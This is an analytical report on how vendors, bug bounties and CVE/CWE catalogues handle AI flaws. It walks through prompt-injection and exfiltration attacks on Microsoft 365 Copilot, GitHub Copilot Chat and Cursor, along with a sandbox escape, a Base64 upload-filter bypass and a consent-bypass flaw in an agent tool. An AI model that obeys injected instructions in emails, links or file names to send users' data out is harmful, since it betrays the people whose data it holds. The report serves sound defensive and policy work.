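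On December 3, 2026, the researchers who found EchoLeak, now at Cato AI Labs, published three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version of Copilot. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that each of the attacks, together called ReLeak, starts with an email the victim doesn't have to open. Microsoft's defences against injected instructions didn't stop them. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Copilot rejected direct commands but followed instructions that looked like legitimate requests.

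| Attack | Reported | Patched | How the instruction got in | How the data got out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | August 31, 2025 | January 13, 2026 | Prompt in a link | Copilot fetched a web address |
| CoSnitch | December 2025 | August 18, 2026 | Prompt in a link | Copilot fetched a web address |
| ReLeak, images | July 29 to August 20, 2026 | November 15, 2026 | Email | Bing fetched an image |
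| ReLeak, documents | July 29 to August 20, 2026 | November 11, 2026 | Email | Microsoft's servers opened a link in a file that Copilot had written |
| ReLeak, code | July 29 to August 20, 2026 | September 17, 2026 | Email | Code got around the sandbox's network block |

### A failed approach or normal hardening

An Ars Technica article that SoylentNews reposted in June 2026 argued that the industry's approach "fails over and over" because vendors can't fix the model's gullibility and build ad hoc guardrails instead. Cato's researchers also concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

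Microsoft presents its repairs as ordinary hardening. After EchoLeak, it told Fortune (2025) that it had updated its products, that customers didn't need to act and that it was adding further "defense-in-depth measures". On this view, a series of new attacks is normal. Web browsers get security patches every few weeks, and few people conclude that browser security has failed.

The dates weaken part of the case against Microsoft, because Varonis reported CoSnitch before Microsoft released the Reprompt fix, so CoSnitch wasn't an attempt to get around that fix. The attacks also affected different products. Varonis states that Reprompt didn't affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, so fixing the consumer version wouldn't necessarily have protected them from ReLeak. And some of the flaws, such as the safeguard that worked only on the first request, were ordinary bugs, and patching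 them was the right response.

The repeated use of the same routes for getting data out is harder to excuse. Reprompt and CoSnitch both used Copilot's ability to fetch web addresses. SearchLeak, which Microsoft patched in June 2026, used Bing to fetch an image. Cato reported another attack through Bing that summer, so Bing could still carry data out of some Copilot answers after the June patch. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* traces leaks through images back to 2023, when Microsoft was the first vendor to address one, and many others followed.

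Thacker suggests that an assistant should fetch only addresses the user supplied. In Reprompt and CoSnitch, Copilot built an address out of stolen text, which software enforcing this rule character for character would have prevented. An attacker could still extract a little information by offering Copilot several ready-made addresses and seeing which one it fetches.

The record supports the criticism that Microsoft left kinds of exit open after seeing attackers use them, which is narrower than Ars Technica's criticism. It doesn't show that Microsoft mistook any patch for a complete fix. Microsoft publicly describes indirect prompt injection as an inherent risk, and outsiders can't see how it closes its tickets. Customers are more likely to make that mistake, as with the EchoLeak advisory.

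Narrow patches are still better than none. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* reported on August 20, 2026, that xAI's chatbot Grok was still leaking users' chats through an attack xAI had known about since June.

Varonis found no sign that criminals had used CoSnitch, and Cato knew of no customers harmed by ReLeak. But businesses have used a similar technique on real users. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026), companies hid prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons that told assistants to remember the companies as trusted sources. This is advertising rather than theft, but like CoSnitch, it relies on prompts in links and on the assistant's lasting memory.

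### A remediable defect excused as a limit of AI

The opposite error is to dismiss a fixable weakness as irreducible, often because part of the finding really is. Models can't reliably separate instructions from data, so an analyst who finds prompt injection anywhere in a report may call the whole finding a known limitation and never examine the other steps in the attack. Willison relays one such report about Google's coding tool Antigravity. Instructions hidden in code comments or documentation could make the tool leak data through an image, and Google classed the report as intended behaviour. By then, several vendors had fixed image leaks in their own products.

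The best-known dispute over how to sort such findings began when the engineer John Russell published four reports about Copilot that Microsoft had rejected. BleepingComputer covered the disagreement on January 6, 2026, and asked in its headline whether such flaws were vulnerabilities or AI limits. According to TecnetOne's summary, the reports covered direct and indirect prompt injection that revealed the system prompt, a way around Copilot's restrictions on file types, and commands run inside Copilot's isolated Linux environment.

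The file-type report drew the most attention. Copilot refuses certain types of file. Russell encoded a forbidden file in Base64, a standard way of writing any file as letters, digits and a few symbols, and uploaded it as plain text, which Copilot accepted. The original file could then be rebuilt and analysed within the session.

Russell argued that this was a failure to validate input. He pointed out that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs, and reasoned that Copilot's behaviour therefore couldn't be an unavoidable property of language models.

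Microsoft replied that the reports were out of scope under its published criteria. Its statement, quoted by Mynavi News, gives three typical reasons for such a decision: the attack crosses no security boundary, it affects only the environment of the person making the request, or it reveals only low-privilege information. Mynavi News takes this to mean that Microsoft considers the behaviour an unavoidable characteristic of AI, but none of the three reasons is about AI. They concern who could be harmed, whereas Russell was arguing about whether the behaviour could be prevented. Better engineering could have helped, as Russell argued, even if Microsoft was right that nobody else was at risk.

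Whether the file-type problem can be fixed depends on what the restriction is meant to achieve. If the policy is that no forbidden file may ever reach a session, blocking base64 won't enforce it. A user could write the file in hexadecimal, reverse it or split it into pieces, and a session that accepts text and runs code could reassemble it. Claude's refusals show that a product can reject the encodings Russell tried, but not that it would reject every possible encoding. If the policy is that an uploaded file can't harm anything outside the session, the sandbox has to enforce it, and the upload check adds little.

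Microsoft's decision was therefore defensible as a judgement about severity. But an administrator who relied on the restriction to keep certain files out of Copilot would have been misled. Microsoft could have prevented that by stating what the check does and doesn't guarantee.

The seriousness of any system prompt leak, including the one Russell found, depends on what the prompt contained. TecnetOne reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, takes the same view.

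Copilot's sandbox is meant for running commands, but in a later case Microsoft treated an escape from it as a flaw to fix. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes how a malicious document let an attacker escape the sandbox, send prompts to the victim's Copilot and read the answers. The sandbox had no internet connection, but the machine running it did. According to a Japanese news report on Head Topics, Lahav's team at the security firm Rubrik reported the flaw in February 2026, and Microsoft fixed it in April and paid a $48,000 bounty.

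Microsoft treated the two reports consistently, since only Lahav's attack crossed a boundary. Still, an attacker usually has to run commands inside a sandbox before escaping from it. A report like Russell's may describe the first step of a later attack, so a vendor that closes the report should keep a record of it in case someone finds a way out of the sandbox.

### Two reports that trusted folders were supposed to cover

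A clearer case of the second error involved no prompt injection. Mindgard, a firm that sells security testing for AI, discovered on December 15, 2025, that Cursor on Windows looked for the program Git in several places, including the project folder the programmer had just opened. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* describes a test in which researchers renamed the Windows calculator `git.exe`, put it in a project and opened the project in Cursor. Calculator windows appeared without a click or a warning, and more kept appearing while the project stayed open. An attacker could have used any program instead.

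Mindgard reported the flaw the same day. After follow-ups and a public appeal for a contact, Cursor's head of security explained that an automated step had failed and invited Mindgard into the company's private bug bounty. HackerOne, which runs the bounty platform, first closed the report as informative and out of scope. When Mindgard objected, HackerOne reopened it, reproduced the flaw and passed the details to Cursor. Mindgard heard nothing further and published on July 14, 2026, 211 days after its first report.

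Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) defended the decision by citing shared responsibility. It argued that customers choose which repositories, prompts, outside content and tools to bring into Cursor, so attacks that rely on malicious material already in them are generally out of scope. Cursor pointed out that the flaw affected only Windows users who opened a folder containing a file with that exact name. It recommended Workspace Trust, a setting that opens untrusted folders in a restricted mode, and apologised for not replying to Mindgard promptly.

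The argument is more reasonable for a prompt than for `git.exe`. Nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore a malicious sentence in a repository, so the customer has to share the risk. The well-known fix for a program that looks for Git in the wrong folder is to give it the full path to the genuine copy, a repair Forkast called trivial when it covered the disclosure. VulnCheck assigned the flaw a CVE number in *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026) and classed it as an untrusted search path, a type of mistake that long predates chatbots. Cursor grouped executable files with prompts, and so applied an excuse that suits irreducible weaknesses to a remediable one.

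In August Cursor made essentially the repair that Forkast had described. It now finds Git by a checked absolute path, rejects any copy in the open folder, and tells users to install version 3.13.25 or later. Cursor had already fixed, in version 2.5, a flaw that did involve prompt injection. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26268* describes how a misled agent could change Git's settings so that a command later ran outside the sandbox. So Cursor could separate a fixable step in an attack from the model's susceptibility to prompt injection, and its response to Mindgard probably resulted as much from poor handling of reports as from a considered view of AI.

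Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* is harder to sort. Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers, adds the names of the files in an open folder to each prompt. Tenable, a security firm, created a file and used its name to ask any AI assistant to read it and follow its instructions. The file contained instructions to run a script that sent a file from the computer to an outside website. A user could then trigger the attack by typing only "hello". It didn't work every time, and some steps required the user's approval, though Tenable noted that programmers may approve such steps quickly without fully understanding them.

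Tenable first contacted GitHub in July 2025 and submitted the report to Microsoft, GitHub's owner, on August 6. On October 3 Microsoft replied that it didn't consider the issue a security vulnerability, because Workspace Trust was designed for malicious files in a project. Tenable reproduced the attack again on October 20. Tenable wrote in its advisory that "a solution will not be released". The advisory's timeline ends on October 22, when Microsoft passed the information to its engineers.

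The model's tendency to obey an instruction in a file name is irreducible. Leaving file names out of the prompt would stop this particular trigger, but the assistant needs a list of the project's files, and it could still encounter the same instruction inside a file it opened later. A sandbox that let scripts contact only approved servers would block the theft more reliably. Workspace Trust helps a programmer who opens a stranger's project just to look around, but it helps much less once the programmer has decided to trust the folder and work in it. Microsoft was right that a control existed, but that control covered only part of the problem, and nothing in Tenable's timeline indicates that Microsoft considered the other links in the attack chain separately.

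### Which error costs more

These are all case reports, and researchers tend to publish the cases that went badly. None of them shows how many prompt injection patches kept working or how many reports were rightly rejected. They show what can happen after each kind of error, but not which kind is more common.

The first error mostly harms customers and the people whose data they hold. They may not notice for a long time. In CoSnitch, the request that carried data out looked like any other page request from Copilot, and the victim of the memory attack saw a normal summary. An old test will also keep passing, because the patch blocks the old wording. The error usually comes to light when somebody finds another wording that works, and an attacker may find it before a researcher does.

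The mistake is also hard to undo. A company that has connected an assistant to its mail, calendar and files has to take away features that its staff now rely on. Stolen data can't be recovered. A server-side patch may leave earlier damage in place. Varonis warned that instructions planted in Copilot's memory survive a password change, and it didn't report that Microsoft's patch removed them.

The second error also harms customers first, but a vendor can correct it with little effort once it decides to. A remediable defect is usually easy to demonstrate because the attack works every time, and a single unexpected calculator window is enough to prove it. Cursor left its flaw open for seven months, then fixed it within weeks of the publicity.

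Customers can remain unsure whether a flaw has been fixed even after the vendor has fixed it. In a Cursor forum post titled *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry for the git.exe (CWE-426)*, a customer wrote that their security team had suspended use of the editor when the news broke. Press reports quoted Cursor as saying it had addressed the problem on July 13, but the customer could find no advisory naming a fixed version. Cursor's statement at that point referred to shared responsibility, but the customer's own tests suggested that the code had changed, which Cursor later confirmed in the same thread.

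The second error lasts longest when nobody challenges it, because once a vendor has attributed a defect to the limits of AI, its engineers have little reason to look at it again, even if they could fix it in an afternoon. Mindgard kept pressing for seven months, but a hobbyist might have given up after the first rejection.

A team that can't tell whether a weakness is irreducible or remediable can make different assumptions for different decisions. It is safer to assume that the weakness is permanent when deciding what the assistant may access, and that a repair exists when deciding whether to keep looking for one. The first assumption makes the assistant somewhat less convenient to use and the second takes some engineering time, but the team can revise either one later.

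### Who gains from each mistake

Vendors have reasons to make both mistakes. Announcing a patch helps end bad press, especially if customers don't have to do anything. Rejecting a report saves engineering time and a possible bounty, and may keep a flaw off the vendor's public record, though in Cursor's case another organisation assigned the CVE number anyway. Publicity probably affects which mistake a vendor makes, since a rejection is easier to maintain while nobody else knows about the report.

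Microsoft offers up to $30,000, and sometimes more, for a qualifying Copilot report, while a report that doesn't qualify may earn only public acknowledgement. This encourages researchers to present a general weakness as a specific bug. Press coverage encourages the opposite, because a fundamental flaw in AI makes a better story than a filter that misses one way of writing a link. EchoLeak's discoverers emphasised the fundamental flaw when they spoke to Fortune, although their attack also needed the gap in the filter.

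Some customers discount such reports for this reason. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports because so many are "overhyped". It still calls a report from the security firm Zenity "sobering reading". Zenity copied a customer service agent built by the consultancy McKinsey and showed that one malicious email could make the copy send out customer data.

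Companies that sell security products also have an interest in how a weakness is labeled. A weakness that no patch can close creates a lasting market for monitoring. Varonis, which sells data security, warns in its account of CoSnitch that most monitoring tools have a blind spot for Copilot, then offers a demonstration of its own product. A company selling a filter against prompt injection would rather customers believe that blocking attacks solves the problem, which encourages the first error.

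None of this makes the findings false. Anyone with a Windows computer and an old version of Cursor could check Mindgard's claim in a few minutes by renaming the calculator. A seller's claims that a weakness is permanent, or that a product has eliminated it, are much harder to check, and the sale depends on them.

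## How vendors, bug bounties and vulnerability catalogues draw the line

A vendor's published rules determine whether a report about an AI product counts as a vulnerability, how urgent it is and whether the researcher gets paid. Most of these rules sort reports by what an attacker could do to somebody else, while public catalogues of weaknesses sort mainly by the kind of mistake that made the attack possible. A customer can't tell directly from either system whether anyone knows a fix.

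### Microsoft rates the harm to other users

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) introduced a separate severity scale for AI, and the company still uses a version of it to sort reports. Microsoft (2026) wrote in May that it was not changing its criteria for when a flaw needs a fix, even though researchers were finding flaws faster. Severity still depends on real-world impact and how easily attackers can exploit the flaw.

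Microsoft's current scale rates prompt injection by its effect on another user and by whether the victim has to click, and it gives adversarial examples the same ratings. If an altered picture made a system hand over somebody's files without a click, Microsoft would rate it critical, just as it would a prompt injection in an email that did the same.

Attacks that extract information from a model are rated by how sensitive the information is. Reconstructing training records is rated important if the data is confidential and low if it is public. Establishing only that a confidential record was in the training data is rated moderate. Copying a highly confidential model by querying it through its normal interface is rated critical. An attack counts only if the attacker can be reasonably confident that the extracted information is correct.

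Content problems go on a separate list, which includes hate speech, deliberate misinformation and details about weapons that the public can't readily find elsewhere. Microsoft gives these reports no severity rating and decides only whether they are in scope, considering how detailed the model's answer was and how available the information already is. A jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon would therefore have no severity rating, rather than a low one.

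Microsoft's bounty payments depend on a flaw's cause as well as its effect. In early 2026 it ran a month-long Copilot bounty for researchers taking part in a hacking event. The bounty paid $10,000 to $30,000 for a critical code injection flaw, depending on the quality of the report, and $2,000 to $8,000 for a critical case of "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection.

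Each report earned only the highest award it qualified for, so researchers had a reason to look for an ordinary defect in the chain. EchoLeak, for example, used a Teams service that fetched any address it received. A critical report on a similar chain could earn up to $20,000 if the chain qualified as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a vendor's own server send a request. That incentive probably helps customers, since the ordinary defect is the part Microsoft can remove.

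Under the same bounty, Microsoft said it would typically pay nothing for reports of a pattern for which it was already investigating broad mitigations. This saves it from paying repeatedly for one underlying problem, but it may also discourage researchers from reporting new routes of a known kind, such as the leaks through images and fetched addresses that kept recurring in Copilot.

### Google's case against paying for jailbreaks

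Google began paying for bugs in generative AI products in 2023 and left out jailbreaks. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives three reasons:

- A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact on users hard to assess.
- Google rewards the first person to report a bug, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same bug.
- Any model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so mitigating them fully may be infeasible.

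Only the last reason concerns whether a fix exists, and it can't have been decisive, because Google pays for some prompt injections even though attackers can also phrase those in endless ways. Google started a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two qualifying examples: an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that sends a summary of the victim's email to the attacker. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the program excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, which it describes as content-related. The two accounts are compatible if Google pays for injections that do something to a victim but not for those that only change what the model writes.

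Google also has trouble reproducing reports of AI bugs. Its staff have to reproduce a bug before they pass it to a product team, and when an attempt fails, they can't tell whether the report is wrong, they made a mistake, or the attack works only about once in a hundred tries. If the attack works that rarely, even 100 failed attempts wouldn't show that the report is wrong. Tuning can also make a problem disappear and come back later.

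With jailbreaks out of scope, about one in six of the roughly 140 AI reports Google received in the first year led a product team to mitigate something, which is similar to the rate for its bounties generally.

Google also draws a distinction that resembles the one between remediable and irreducible weaknesses. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* separates a security vulnerability, where a loophole "requires a fix", from an abuse risk, which is often inherent to a product feature. Google holds that it often shouldn't disable such a feature and should instead add protections against large-scale misuse. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers, for instance, can carry spam however well its programmers write it. The distinction may still guide Google's engineers, but when the company set up its AI bounty in 2025, it combined the rewards for abuse and security issues into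 a single table.

Google wants researchers to report jailbreaks through the feedback button in each product, not through its bug bounty, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has given the clearest argument for drawing the line at whether a flaw can be fixed. In a statement quoted by the Edinburgh researchers Piao, Li and Woods, it says that model safety issues don't suit a bug bounty because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Its policy on CVE numbers likewise excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and sends them to separate channels (OpenAI, 2025).

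The policy doesn't mention prompt injection by name. An injection that stole a user's data would seem to meet its definition of a technical vulnerability, which covers anything that could reasonably compromise confidentiality. But OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers only for software it distributes, not for flaws on its own servers. Microsoft does assign them for Copilot, which also runs on the vendor's servers. Equally serious attacks on ChatGPT and Copilot could therefore leave very different public records, and a difference between the two products' CVE counts would mostly reflect the vendors' policies for assigning the numbers.

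Anthropic, by contrast, expanded its bounty to include attacks on its models' safeguards. It has concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden questions. This focus partly addresses Google's objection about duplicates, because far fewer jailbreaks work that widely. Anthropic can have reason to pay for them without expecting to fix jailbreaks completely, because a vendor can use information about where its current safeguards fail even if people keep finding new jailbreaks.

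### What 264 AI vendors accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines how common these positions are. The University of Edinburgh team took 264 companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched bounty platforms, company websites and the standard files where websites publish security contacts. They found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 of them (36%). About 40% of the 264 ran a bug bounty, and 16% accepted reports without paying for them. Most of the rest gave only a contact address.

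Only 48 companies, 18% of the sample, mentioned AI problems in their policies. The researchers found 140 mentions of specific problems in those policies and recorded whether each was in or out of scope. The percentages below are shares of those mentions, so several are based on very few mentions.

| Problem | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of data access, authorisation or authentication | 19 | 0 | 100% |
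| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The study's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, but one mention out of seven is 14%. The 71% for prompt injection is easy to misread because it covers only the 14 policies that took a position. The 10 that accepted such reports are less than 4% of the 264 companies.

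A company may still fix AI vulnerabilities when its policy doesn't mention them. Piao and colleagues note that Cursor, which had such a policy, had patched a vulnerability in which a prompt injection let an attacker run code. They classed 115 companies as silent on AI vulnerabilities, while only seven explicitly refused all AI reports.

When a policy described a problem by the security promise it broke, such as access to another customer's data, the problem was nearly always in scope. Problems described by a technique or by the model's output were in scope much less often. A researcher who gets a chatbot to reveal another customer's order could report this as a jailbreak or as unauthorised data access, and the second is much more likely to be in scope. This supports Thacker's advice to name a finding after what the attacker achieved.

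The vendors' stated reasons for exclusion also show that they rarely sort by fixability. Only two said a patch wasn't possible, while eight cited insufficient impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said such problems couldn't be reproduced reliably, and four accepted the risk as low. "Expected behaviour" may sometimes mean that no fix exists, but it can also describe a deliberate setting.

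The study covers vendors' written policies up to August 2025, before Google's new AI bounty, and doesn't measure how vendors handle reports. It also finds that discrimination, toxic output and misinformation made up 41% of the reported incidents involving these vendors, while about 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, which probably inflates the 41% figure, but the gap is large.

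### Should gradient descent have a CVE number?

Bounty rules concern one vendor's products. A weakness that belongs to no vendor is a harder case for the catalogues. In 2020, CERT/CC warned of one such weakness in classifiers trained by gradient descent. It published the warning under its own number, VU#425163, without a CVE identifier. Spring and colleagues, who worked at CERT/CC, then asked what would happen if the weakness were given one.

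Spring and colleagues went through the CVE rules of the time in order. An issue had to count as a vulnerability if the product's owner said it was one, but nobody owns gradient descent. An issue should also count if it violated a product's security policy, and they suggested that a classifier's acceptable error rate could serve as such a policy. Finally, an organisation that assigns CVE numbers could count any issue with a negative impact, which this one was likely to have in at least some products.

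The counting rule then required a single CVE identifier for gradient descent, rather than one for each product, because nobody knew a secure way to train a model with it. The remaining rules raised no obstacle and did not allow assigners to consider anything else, so under a literal reading, gradient descent qualified for an identifier.

A CVE number usually comes with a CVSS score, which is based on the reasonable worst case. Spring and colleagues assumed that an attacker could reach the classifier over a network and use a simple automated attack, without an account or any action by a user. The damage could spread beyond the classifier to a car that relies on it, so they marked the scope as changed. They rated the harm to integrity as high because the classifier gives wrong answers, and to availability as high because the car could crash. They rated the harm to confidentiality as none.

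The CVSS formula turns those ratings into about 3.9 points for ease of attack and 5.8 for impact, then multiplies the sum by 1.08 because the scope changed. The result is about 10.4, which is capped at the maximum of 10.0. If the same kind of classifier sorted holiday photographs, the worst an attacker could do might be to get a few into the wrong album. With low harm to integrity, none to availability and an unchanged scope, the score would be 5.3. Both scores describe the same algorithm, so the 10.0 mainly reflects the choice of a car as the application. Spring and colleagues thought the maximum score was probably unreasonable and suspected that CVSS was at fault.

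Several of CERT/CC's analysts thought VU#425163 belonged in a catalogue of weakness types such as CWE instead. One concern was that the algorithm had no owner. Another was that using gradient descent doesn't make a product exploitable if no attacker can influence its inputs. The most practical objection was that a CVE number would have given many organisations a deadline they couldn't meet. Their policies require them to fix every known vulnerability promptly, and in US government rules "known" usually means listed in a database that requires a CVE number, but the only known remedy for VU#425163 was defence in depth.

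Scanners would also have had difficulty finding affected products. They check a program's version against a list of affected versions, but vendors rarely disclose which algorithm they used to train the model inside a product.

Spring and colleagues considered assigning CVE numbers to trained models instead. Their example, which they nicknamed CVE-tee, was a T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from systems that detect people. A CVE entry for one model and one attack could include useful advice, such as switching to infrared cameras, because a pattern that fools those is harder to make than a printed shirt. But every trained model known at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who understood its defences, so every new model would have been released with unresolved CVEs. Researchers might also have stopped sharing models to avoid the stigma. Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation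 on either idea.

### CVE rules since August 2026

The tension the analysts found remains in the rules. The version of the *Operational Rules* that the CVE Program put into force on August 25, 2026 still requires a single number when a shared function has no secure use. It also directs assigners to number a vulnerability whether or not a fix is available. So the analysts' worry about deadlines has no basis in the CVE Program's rules, though it may reflect how organisations use the numbers.

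CVE assigners give separate numbers to prompt injection flaws in particular products. Under a literal reading of the single-number rule, these flaws could all share one number if no application can use a language model securely on untrusted text. Separate numbers are defensible because an application can often use a model safely for a narrower purpose, for example by giving it no way to send data out, and because the rules favour separate numbers when the assigner is unsure.

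Other rules do more of the sorting:

- An assigner may not refuse or grant a number solely because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud.
- A behaviour with no security impact shouldn't count as a vulnerability.
- Getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection method usually doesn't count either, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw.
- Vulnerabilities that developers can fix independently should have different numbers.

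The rule on imperfect detection matters most for AI. Classifiers are expected to miss some attacks, so a new wording that gets past a prompt injection classifier would normally get no number. Copilot's guardrail in SearchLeak was different because it ran only after the browser had displayed part of the answer, which is an implementation flaw. The rule therefore separates irreducible weaknesses from remediable defects reasonably well, at least for filters.

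Practice matches the rule on independent fixes less closely. SearchLeak combined several defects that Microsoft could have repaired separately, but the whole chain has one CVE number. Separate numbers would have let customers see which defects were still unfixed. At a CVE forum in July 2026, one speaker called for records that show how vulnerabilities combine into attack chains. The notes from the CVE Program (2026) record no clear consensus on how far broader changes to the programme should go.

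Guidance for AI has come more slowly. In October 2025 the CVE Board (2025), which approves the rules, discussed a draft playbook on when AI flaws should get CVE numbers. The working group behind it emphasised that most problems arise in applications, not models. Keller complains in *No CVE, no problem?*, a post for the security firm Zafran, that the industry still has no agreed standard for an "AI vulnerability" and that reporting is therefore inconsistent.

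NVIDIA has proposed two conditions for giving a flaw in a model its own number in a vulnerability catalogue. The model must have failed at its intended task in a way that violates a security property, and the problem must be specific enough to that model for the number to help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks either condition is almost never met. It compares a model to a database behind a badly written website. The database answers the attacker's queries correctly, and the flaw is in the website that passed them on. NVIDIA's one possible exception is a deliberately poisoned model, because the backdoor is in a particular file that users can identify and replace.

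NVIDIA's second question is close to a test of whether a weakness is remediable, and it gives a good reason not to assign every jailbreak a catalogue number. But a number can help users who have no patch to install, since they may decide to disconnect the product.

### Weakness entries with a remedy in the name

CWE has gained the kind of entries that CERT/CC's analysts wanted. When Spring and colleagues wrote in 2020, it had one entry for attacks on machine learning, CWE-1039, on inadequate detection or handling of adversarial inputs. MITRE substantially revised that entry in CWE 4.17. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* now groups the AI entries, with a category for those that apply only to AI. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced CWE 5.0 on October 28.

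Prompt injection has the entry CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". An employee of the security firm Praetorian submitted it in June 2024, and it entered the catalogue in version 4.16, according to a copy of its history hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. The name follows the pattern of older entries such as the one for SQL injection, and it implies that proper neutralisation is possible. But according to CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, there is often "no way for the model to differentiate" malicious prompt language from the rest. GCVE's *CWE 1427* adds that the damage to integrity and access control depends on how the application uses the model.

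A related entry, CWE-1426, avoids this difficulty. MITRE applies it to products that fail to properly validate the output of a generative AI component when that output can't be directly controlled. Under this definition, the model's unreliability is a given and the mistake is in the surrounding code, which a developer can fix. CWE-1426 would describe the remediable link in Semantic Kernel's city-name flaw more usefully than CWE-1427.

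Assigners file different kinds of problems under CWE-1427. In August 2026 GCVE listed a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools for building agents. One tool, which runs Python code, was supposed to ask a person for consent first. A crafted prompt could make the agent call it through a second tool, which handles several calls at once, and pass a setting that turned off the consent request. Amazon fixed the flaw in version 0.8.5. A program can always reject that setting when it comes from a model, so the consent bypass was a remediable defect, although the agent presumably still follows crafted prompts.

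GCVE also has a record of an older flaw in GitLab, a code management platform, that let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private issue. The record lists three fixed versions, but its description doesn't show whether GitLab closed the route to private issues or only made the injection less likely to work. An analyst could learn from the CWE-1427 label on both records that each attack involved a prompt, but not whether either product was now safe from further attacks of this kind.

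Irreducible weaknesses are also hard to find in the CVE list as a whole. To study AI flaws disclosed between 2021 and 2025, Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, had to build a system of AI agents that sorted the records into non-AI flaws, flaws in the AI supply chain and attacks on the model itself.

### Scores for AI flaws

Ordinary CVSS works adequately when the flaw is in a particular product, because the analyst knows what the product can do. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+28* (2026) describes a Copilot flaw in which hidden instructions in a file or email could manipulate summaries and disclose information. It scores 7.1, based on high harm to confidentiality, low harm to integrity and the need for some user action, none of which is specific to AI. But CVSS rates the difficulty of an attack only as "low" or "high", so it can't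 distinguish an injection that works every time from one that works once in a thousand attempts. The record also lists no affected versions, so customers can't use it to check whether they have the repaired Copilot.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) project starts from CVSS and adjusts for traits of the agent, such as how independently it acts, which tools it can use and whether it keeps a memory. This makes sense as a measure of potential harm, since the same injection does more damage through an agent that can pay invoices than through one that can only write summaries. But the score wouldn't show whether a fix exists, because taking a tool away from an agent should lower it without changing the model.

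Spring and colleagues preferred that each organisation set priorities according to its own circumstances instead of one universal number. With one such method, SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), an analyst decides how quickly to act by answering questions such as whether the flaw is being exploited and how much harm it is likely to cause. The SSVC information already in the Strands record lists no known exploitation. A car maker and a photo service could use this method to reach different decisions about the same classifier without arguing over whether it should score 10.0.

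### Cause against effect

Sorting by effect is the right way to decide what to work on first, because nobody has to understand the model to do it. If an attacker can read another customer's messages, the vendor should act quickly whether the route was SQL injection or prompt injection. An effect is also easier to demonstrate than a cause, and most cases of theft have a clear rating on Microsoft's scale.

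The weakness of Microsoft's scale is that it treats harm as something that crosses a boundary between users, so it would leave the injection that fooled the log-reading model unrated. For the same reason, a jailbreak in a user's own session looks harmless, even if the user then uses the answer to hurt somebody. Vendors handle some of these cases through separate safety channels, but those seldom have published severity ratings or rewards.

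Sorting by cause captures weaknesses that sorting by effect misses. The log-reading model's mistake fits CWE-1427, and a developer who reads that entry can recognise the same weakness in another product before anyone exploits it. Cause is also the better guide to how long a problem will last, provided that the analyst has split the chain first. Otherwise, people choose whichever cause they find most interesting. OWASP's list of risks for language model applications mixes causes and effects. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the top three for 2026 as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. A single email that makes an assistant send out a client's file is an example of all three.

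A cause label also doesn't show whether a flaw can be fixed, as the Strands flaw illustrates. The label covers a family of problems, whereas whether a fix exists depends on the product, its function and the policy at stake. Vendors' scope rules are even less reliable evidence of whether a flaw can be fixed. Microsoft excludes system prompt leaks because it doesn't consider them vulnerabilities, though a developer can easily keep a password out of a prompt. It also rates a zero-click prompt injection as critical, even though nobody can make a model immune to future injections.

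## Running a vulnerability programme when some findings never close

Severity scores and CWE labels don't show whether a weakness can be fixed, so the security team has to record that itself. An ordinary ticket is a poor place to do so, because a ticket for a weakness nobody can fix stays overdue until somebody closes it to reduce the overdue count.

A security team can sort its findings into two linked tracks. Remediable defects go into ordinary tickets, each with an owner, a deadline and a test that must pass before the ticket closes. Irreducible weaknesses go into a standing register, where each entry stays open and has a date by which a named person must decide again whether to keep running the system.

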